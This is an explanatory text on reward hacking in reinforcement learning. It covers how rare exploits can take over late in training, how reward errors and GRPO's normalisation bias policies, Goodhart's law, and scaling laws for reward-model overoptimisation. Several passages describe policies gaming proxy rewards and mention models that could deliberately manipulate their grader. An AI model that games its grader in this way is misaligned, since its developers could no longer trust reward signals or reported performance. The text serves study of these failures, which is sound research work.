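Take a policy with only a few possible outputs. The network gives each output i a number θᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + …)

If output i earns the proxy reward rᵢ, the expected reward is V = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … A policy gradient step changes each logit in proportion to its effect on V. A small increase in θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The total effect on V is

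pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) = pᵢ(rᵢ − V)

The term rᵢ − V is the output's advantage, its reward minus the current average reward. Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage.

The probability appears in this formula because the policy generates its own training data. A real algorithm cannot add up the effects of every possible output, so it samples some from the current policy, has the grader score them, and makes those that score above average more likely. An output with a probability of 1 percent turns up about once in a hundred samples, so it has few chances to influence training. If it never turns up, it gets no direct reinforcement, however highly the grader would have scored it. Every update also changes which examples the policy will produce next, whereas in supervised learning the examples stay the same.

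Expected return is a linear function of the probabilities, but training adjusts the logits, and the return is not concave in the logits. A concave function only gets less steep on the way up, whereas this one can be almost flat far from its highest value. Suppose one output earns 1 and another earns 0. When their logits are equal, raising the better output's logit increases the return at a rate of 0.25. When the better output's logit is lower by 5, the rate is only 0.0066. A policy that strongly favours the worse output therefore improves very slowly at first, and can spend a long time on a plateau well below the best return.

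Small initial differences in probability also grow. If outputs i and j earn the same reward, they have the same advantage A, and the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate (pᵢ − pⱼ)A. While A is positive, the ratio shifts further towards the likelier output. Suppose two solutions both earn 1, a failure earns 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 6, 3 and 91 percent. By the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, the likelier solution is about 28 times as common as the other, up from twice. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ratio keeps rising between any two behaviours that tie for the highest reward but start with different probabilities. If a grader rewards an honest solution and an exploit equally, the starting policy largely determines which one becomes dominant.

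### An exploit that takes over late

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 0.7 for honest work, 1.0 for an exploit and 0 for a failure. The policy starts at 5 percent honest work, 1 percent exploit and 94 percent failure. The average reward is 0.045, so the advantage is 0.655 for honest work and 0.955 for the exploit. The logit for honest work grows at 0.05 × 0.655 = 0.0328, and the logit for the exploit grows at 0.01 × 0.955 = 0.0096. The logit for honest work therefore grows about 3.4 times faster, although its reward is lower.

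The table shows how the policy changes over time, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. Per unit of time, an action's logit changes by the action's probability times its advantage.

| Time | Honest work | Exploit | Failure | Advantage of honest work | Advantage of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 50% | 3% | 47% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
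| 100 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 280 | 49% | 50% | 1% | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| 350 | 3% | 97% | 0% | −0.29 | 0.01 |

Honest work spreads first and reduces the exploit's share for a while. But as failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.7 and the advantage of honest work shrinks toward zero. At about time 145 it turns negative, and from then on only the exploit has a positive advantage. The exploit is still so rare that the outputs barely change for another hundred units. Then it goes from 10 to 90 percent of outputs in about 45 units. A developer who inspected this policy at any time between 30 and 250 would have found honest work in more than 90 percent of outputs. If the exploit is worthless, the true return rises and then falls.

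The honest phase never happens if the exploit starts at 10 percent, honest work at 5 percent and failure at 85 percent. The average reward is then 0.135, so the exploit's logit grows at a rate of 0.0865 and that of honest work at 0.0283. With honest work still at 5 percent, the exploit needs a starting probability of only about 3.4 percent for its logit to grow faster from the beginning. It then keeps growing faster, because honest work has the smaller advantage and a rising average reward reduces that advantage by a larger proportion.

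Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, published a similar toy model in 2026, in which an honest approach solves 80 percent of tasks and a hack always earns full reward. If the hack started out rare enough, the honest approach spread first, but long enough training ended in the hack. Geodesic also simulated training on small samples, where chance matters more. Some runs happened to sample the hack early and settled on it, even from starting points that led to honest work under exact gradients. One well-behaved training run is therefore weak evidence that another run from the same starting policy will behave as well.

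Making the exploit rarer at the start delays it roughly in proportion. If the policy otherwise does the task as intended, an exploit that starts at 1 percent overtakes the intended behaviour after about 180 units, and one that starts at 0.1 percent after about 1,700. The delay may be longer in a real run, because the algorithm has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it. If an exploit has a probability of 2 percent, a group of eight samples has an 85 percent chance of not including it.

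Experiments with deliberately faulty graders fit this account. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, describes one in which researchers made the grader for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained a particular trigger. The drop in accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's advantage and its initial frequency. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct grader. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The formula predicts this for a policy that solves most problems without the trigger, because the trigger's average reward of 0.5 is below the policy's average.

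### The highest-paid behaviour and the nearest one

The exploit in the table is the global optimum of the proxy, but a policy can also settle on an exploit that earns less proxy reward than honest work. If we swap the rewards and starting probabilities, the exploit earns 0.7 and starts at 5 percent, while honest work earns 1.0 and starts at 1 percent. The arithmetic is the same with the labels exchanged, so the policy uses the exploit more than 90 percent of the time from time 30 to about 255.

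These cases look the same at time 100, when the policy is using an exploit. Scoring the intended behaviour on the proxy, as in the boat race, tells them apart. If the intended behaviour scores higher than the exploit, the policy is stuck at a local optimum, and longer training or more exploration can get it out. Training the starting policy on a few examples of the intended behaviour may be enough.

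In this simple setting, the low-reward exploit is a plateau rather than a local optimum, because the intended behaviour still has a positive advantage. But the gradient towards that behaviour is so small that training may end before the policy switches to it. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, a mixture of fixed behaviours always ends up concentrated on the highest-reward ones. That guarantee can fail when outputs share parameters, because making one output more likely may then make another less likely.

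### Reward errors that help, harm or make no difference

If the effect of an output depends on its probability and its advantage, so must the effect of an error in its reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this to sort reward errors by how they affect the true reward during training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Maximising the proxy can lead to the bad output |
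| A bad output gets a middling score and starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | Its advantage is negative, so it does not attract probability |
| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | Benign | It has almost no influence on the updates |
| A mediocre output gets a low score and starts out likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial | The policy no longer stalls on it |

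In the worked example, the initial average is 0.045, so if the grader gave a worthless answer 0.03 instead of 0, that answer would still have a negative advantage and become rarer. But if the grader scores the best output below the average, training pushes the policy away from it.

The claim about unlikely outputs needs qualifying, since an exploit that started at a probability of 1 percent eventually took over. Shang and colleagues prove that the trained policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced, but only for a limited time and only if the misscored outputs are rare enough. The maximum initial probability that these outputs can have shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest case, keeping the two policies within 1 percentage point of each other for one unit of time requires an initial probability below about one in a million. For ten units, it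 must be below 10⁻⁴⁵. The theorem explains why rare errors have little effect at first, but it guarantees little about long training.

#### Attraction to mediocre outputs

Their main theorem concerns a policy that stalls even when its reward is entirely correct. The best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and everything else earns −1. If the mediocre output is much more likely than the best one at first, the mediocre output's logit grows faster and the probability of the best output falls. By the time the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output, the gradient has almost vanished. If a faulty proxy gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the policy moves straight to the best output and reaches a high true reward sooner. The time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

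The proof bounds the time the policy needs in terms of p, the best output's initial probability. This time is at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most on the order of p^(−1) with the faulty one. The ratio between the bounds grows slowly as p shrinks, reaching about 5, ignoring constants, when p is one in a billion. However, the actual time needed with the correct reward may be much longer than its lower bound.

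The delay also depends on how similar the outputs' features are. The theorem assumes that the network represents the outputs by unrelated features, so reinforcing one output affects another only through the average reward and the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. Shang and colleagues also prove that the policy may never reach the best output if its features and those of the mediocre output point in opposing directions. If the features are similar, learning the mediocre output does not necessarily delay learning the best one.

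Their theory assumes a softmax policy over fixed features instead of a deep network, exact gradients, and a single prompt. To test whether the conclusion holds without these simplifying assumptions, the researchers trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When the model initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

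Partial credit isn't always a mistake. In some of Shang and colleagues' other tests, the model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other at the start, yet it quickly learned both under partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward. They also cite earlier work in which policies that almost never fully succeeded at the start did better when trained with partial credit and then an all-or-nothing reward than with the all-or-nothing reward alone.

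They also used the theory to revise a measure of reward model quality. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. The revised measure ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training should not make such answers more likely. The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so most of what makes a reward model good for training remains unexplained.

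### What the starting policy already contains

The formula suggests that training mostly selects among behaviours the policy already has. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this directly by training the language model Gemma 3 1B on transcripts in which it answered multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The model then used each name about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it almost always answered as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent with label A and fell from 40 percent to zero with label B, although the questions were the same. Neither names nor refusals were part of the reward, but training made Alice's whole pattern of behaviour more common, including her refusals on label B.

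That model was deliberately artificial, but selection also appears in more ordinary training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. Some copies learned to work forwards from the input, some learned to work backwards from the result, and some learned both methods. Reinforcement learning on harder problems brought the copies with both methods to at least 95 percent accuracy, because they learned which method suited which problem. Copies that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60 percent, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50 percent. The copies got better at the methods they had, but the researchers saw no new method emerge. By this account, a policy will not find an exploit that was not among the methods it started with.

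Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can overcome that limit. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. Many test problems were too long to solve step by step within the permitted output length. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning first made individual steps more reliable. Later the network began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems. It could then solve many of the hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

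These results differ partly because "new" can mean different things. The shortcuts were new procedures, but the network had already learned every rule they combined. An exploit could arise in the same way. A policy that never produces the complete exploit may still produce its components, and each component can become more common if it raises the reward by itself.

The same experiment shows which components spread. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. For any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut, the update is proportional to

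(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

Most invalid shortcuts became rare because they appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Fine-tuning on the successful answers alone removed far fewer of them, since it copied any invalid steps those answers contained. But a success is any answer the grader accepts, so an exploit that fools the grader appears mainly among the successes. Comparing successes with failures, which filtered out invalid shortcuts here, would therefore reinforce the exploit.

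### Why simple policies may come first

In the examples so far, each output had its own logit or a fixed set of features. In a deep network, many parameters jointly produce the behaviour, and some behaviours require more precise parameter settings than others. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, argue that this difference in precision affects the order in which policies appear. They measure regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, using the training reward.

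Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a trained network's parameters is a region of nearby settings whose regret is higher by less than some tolerance. The volume of this region shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter, and λ measures how fast. Halving the tolerance cuts the volume to about a quarter if λ is 2, and to about a thousandth if λ is 10. A policy with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings do almost as well.

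The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it as episodes accumulate. After n episodes, the region around a policy with regret G and coefficient λ has a free energy of approximately

F = nG + λ log n

and the learner favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.3 and a coefficient of 28, while a complex one has a regret of 0.1 and a coefficient of 126. After 1,000 episodes their free energies are 493 and 970, so the learner favours the simple policy. After 10,000 they are about 3,260 and 2,160, and the learner favours the complex one. The switch comes at roughly 4,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues therefore predict that training moves in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

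They tested this on a grid where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it took a shortest path to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimated coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose sharply as regret fell.

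The order fits the prediction, but the experiment does not establish that simplicity caused it. The worked example also has a long plateau followed by a sudden switch, though it has no measure of complexity. The rising coefficient is more distinctive evidence, but it comes from one small environment, with settings chosen because most runs showed both transitions. With some other settings, the network skipped the middle phase. It is also not yet known how closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner. In a follow-up on the same grid, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that the network kept getting simpler after its policy had almost stopped changing. The coefficient therefore reflects both the behaviour and how the network implements it.

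The mouse's reward was correct, so the experiment contains no exploit. If the theory carries over to misspecified rewards, a policy may adopt a simple exploit before a more complex intended behaviour, even if the intended behaviour earns more. For example, a network can probably represent "make the answer longer" more easily than "make the answer better". A complex exploit would tend to appear late, if it earns enough to be worth the complexity.

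### Preferences that the optimiser adds

The rule of probability times advantage describes the plain policy gradient. Practical algorithms rescale this gradient, which can favour some behaviours over others with the same reward. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its original form also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length in tokens (word fragments).

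*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the division by length biases training. Suppose two correct answers each have an advantage of 1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 400. Each token gets a push of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one, so training favours short correct answers. Among wrong answers, it favours long ones, because they get a weaker penalty per token. The policy therefore has an incentive to write longer answers when it is likely to be wrong, even though the reward does not depend on length.

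Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for part of the growth in answer length during training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When they removed both divisions and kept the same kind of reward, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as it had with them. They also found division by length in every popular open-source version of PPO (an older algorithm) that they examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base when training averaged over each answer's tokens.

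The direction of the bias depends on the task and the algorithm. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A good answer with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, short answers were more likely to have a positive advantage, so dividing by length pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is fairly weak in GRPO, where rewarded and penalised answers roughly balance, but stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO. In GSPO, rewarded answers dominate the update, and answers keep getting shorter.

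A different average does not necessarily solve the problem. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) compares averaging within each answer with averaging over all the tokens in a group. Averaging over all tokens gives more weight to the correct or the incorrect answers, whichever are longer. Averaging within each answer avoids this but gives every answer equal weight regardless of its length.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 16 with eight successes, each success has a normalised advantage of 1. If there is only one success, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the extra weight is useful if the rare success came from good reasoning, but a lucky guess gets just as much. They calculate that 56 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics training set have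 answers from a limited range, but for more than half of those problems a random guess has at most a 1 percent chance of being right. The concern is more serious for multiple-choice questions and for exploits. If only one of 16 attempts at a hard question succeeds, and it does so by exploiting a flaw in the grader, that attempt gets 3.87 times the weight of a success on a question the policy solves half the time.

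Wang and colleagues kept the grader and training problems the same but replaced the advantage formula with one that gives every success the same weight. On a model with half a billion parameters, average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.2 to 36.6 percent, although accuracy on one of them fell from 56.6 to 53.6 percent. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore attributes such distortions to how GRPO normalises and averages, not to the rewards. It adds that removing both divisions makes the gradient noisier, which is a reason to keep them.

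Random rewards are a more direct way to look for preferences that come from the optimiser. If a grader assigns 0 or 1 by coin toss, no answer has a higher expected advantage than any other, and the plain policy gradient is zero on average. Yet *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts experiments in which random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math, with less consistent gains for other model families. One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits the relative change an update can make to a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but a probability of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains how this asymmetry could amplify answers that the model already favours, which would help a model whose favourite answers are usually right. It also cites researchers who found that random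 rewards do not reliably help and can do harm, and who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that some runs without clipping also did well, so clipping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

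## Do stronger optimisation and more capable agents make it worse?

Stronger optimisation is likely to make reward hacking worse, because an exploit that starts out rare can take over late in training. Measurements broadly support this, though some faulty proxies held up under heavy optimisation. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results on whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more, as one would expect given that they are better at finding whatever scores well.

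### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55, but only half of that, 1.77, is quality. A perfect grader would have picked an answer with an average quality of 2.51. With 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. Quality still rises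 as the gap between score and quality grows, so this mechanism cannot by itself explain a fall in the true reward.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount each score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and quality has a variance of 1, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. An answer that scores 4 with an error variance of 4 has an expected quality of only 0.8, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice.

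Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those anyone used to check the measure. A reward model may correctly learn that, among ordinary answers, longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers far too long to be useful. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning.

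Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The usual illustration is a possibly untrue story that authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A policy can run into noise, unfamiliar outputs and misleading correlations without intending to, but a model that reasons about its grader could also manipulate the grader deliberately.

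### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of capability in 2022, using their nine misspecified proxies in four simulated settings. The agent drove some of the cars in a traffic system, set restrictions during a pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers had written both reward functions, so they could train on the proxy and track the true reward. This is what happened as they enlarged the policy's network:

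| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
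| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let cars merge from the ramp onto the highway. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the ramp and block the others behind it. Highway traffic then flowed faster, which raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the highway. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

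Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More virus testing gave the pandemic agent a clearer view of infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it first rose along with the proxy and then fell.

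Larger networks did no harm with four of the nine proxies, just as the kitchen robot trained on the 3-point proxy ended up tidying. The researchers designed these proxies to illustrate kinds of error, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The networks were also small and learned only from the proxy, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want before reinforcement learning begins.

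### The overoptimisation curves

Network size and training time are rough measures of optimisation pressure. For language models, researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability)

The average is over the new policy's outputs. If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 150 attempts, its KL is ln 150, or about 5. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

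Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes with this distance. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO.

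The gold reward rose and then fell in both cases. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's reward set to zero, these curves fitted well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the gain fades and reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

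| n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where n is about 150. The curve is flat near the top, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 150 loses only 5 percent of the gain. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, where n is about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

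Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β doubles the best true reward and moves the peak to d = 4, where the gain had previously fallen to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is even more sensitive to β. With α at 1, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

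Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did to achieve a similar gain. KL is therefore a poor way to compare methods, because the size of a policy change does not determine how much it affects the reward. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

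Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Contrary to their expectations, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same for both policies. This is evidence against a simple link between policy size and the tendency to exploit the proxy, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

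These experiments treated the gold model as the true reward, so the curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model and leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, to try to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may not protect the true reward at all if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly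 than any exponential as *x* grows.

Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. A policy can add at least 10 to its average proxy reward by giving outputs with errors above t in a fraction 10/t of cases, and otherwise behaving as before. The cost in KL depends on the tail:

| Error above t | Share of outputs | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
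|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can make the KL arbitrarily small by using rarer and more extreme outputs. Nearly all its outputs stay the same, and so does their true quality, but the proxy reward increases a lot. In the light-tailed case, extreme outputs are so rare that making them even slightly more common raises the KL a lot, and the same gain always requires a KL of about 10.

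Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result catastrophic because optimisation leaves the true reward no higher than it was at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

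Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, but the proof also assumes that true quality has no upper bound and that the errors are independent of it. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model's errors depend on quality if it overrates confident answers and those answers are more often wrong.

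They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. The larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution on 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that using it in 1 percent of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Choosing the best of 1.7 million answers would produce the same KL divergence, according to the best-of-n formula.

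The theorem proves that these harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and KL both grow during training. A bounded reward, such as 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing, rules out heavy tails. It can still be misspecified, since a program that passes the tests by cheating gets the full reward.

### What later studies changed

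The 2022 curves came from models that are now small and old, but their basic shape has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when another language model's judgements replaced the gold reward. Smaller policies and those kept closer to their starting point relied most on simple features such as length. An explicit correction for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

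Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Data limits the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

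They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward across dataset sizes, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. The experiment shows that gains from more data shrink very quickly, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning.

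The theory helps explain why the true reward falls. In one of the proofs, the proxy for each answer is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The expected true reward of any policy that relies on those comparisons then equals its expected proxy reward, so more optimisation cannot lower the true reward on average. An ordinary reward model lacks this property because it can give a high score to an answer even when the comparisons provide almost no information about it.

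*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that acted as judges while other models learned to write stories. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge chose between them, and training made stories like the chosen one more likely. A larger judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold verdicts, the standard for comparison, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings like those used to rank chess players.

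Larger judges usually produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how well it worked in training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that answered immediately, but produced a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. Further training of one judge raised its accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 percent but made it worse at training a policy. A possible reason is the one Fluri and colleagues gave, that training moves the policy away from the data used to test the judge.

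Weakening the constraint on the policy fiftyfold also raised the peak gold rating in this experiment, from 357 to 1,122. These policies had not yet reached the point where more optimisation does harm. A developer who stopped training early to avoid overoptimisation would have lost most of the improvement.

The effect of policy size depended on the judge. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but at about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the smaller ones near the end. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had no effect on the peak, but the two results may not conflict, because Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL and Raychev and colleagues counted training steps.

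The gold judge has faults too. In one setting, a policy trained by an immediate judge had the higher gold rating, but 94 percent of its best-rated stories began with the same line. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose the immediate judge's policy in 42, which is close to chance. Part of the gold rating may therefore reflect the gold judge's biases.

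Larger reward models are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good answers and answers designed to exploit the model. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of cases, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and training data, whereas these eight came from different developers. Size seems to help, other things being equal, but differences in training can outweigh its effect.

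### Do more capable models exploit less?

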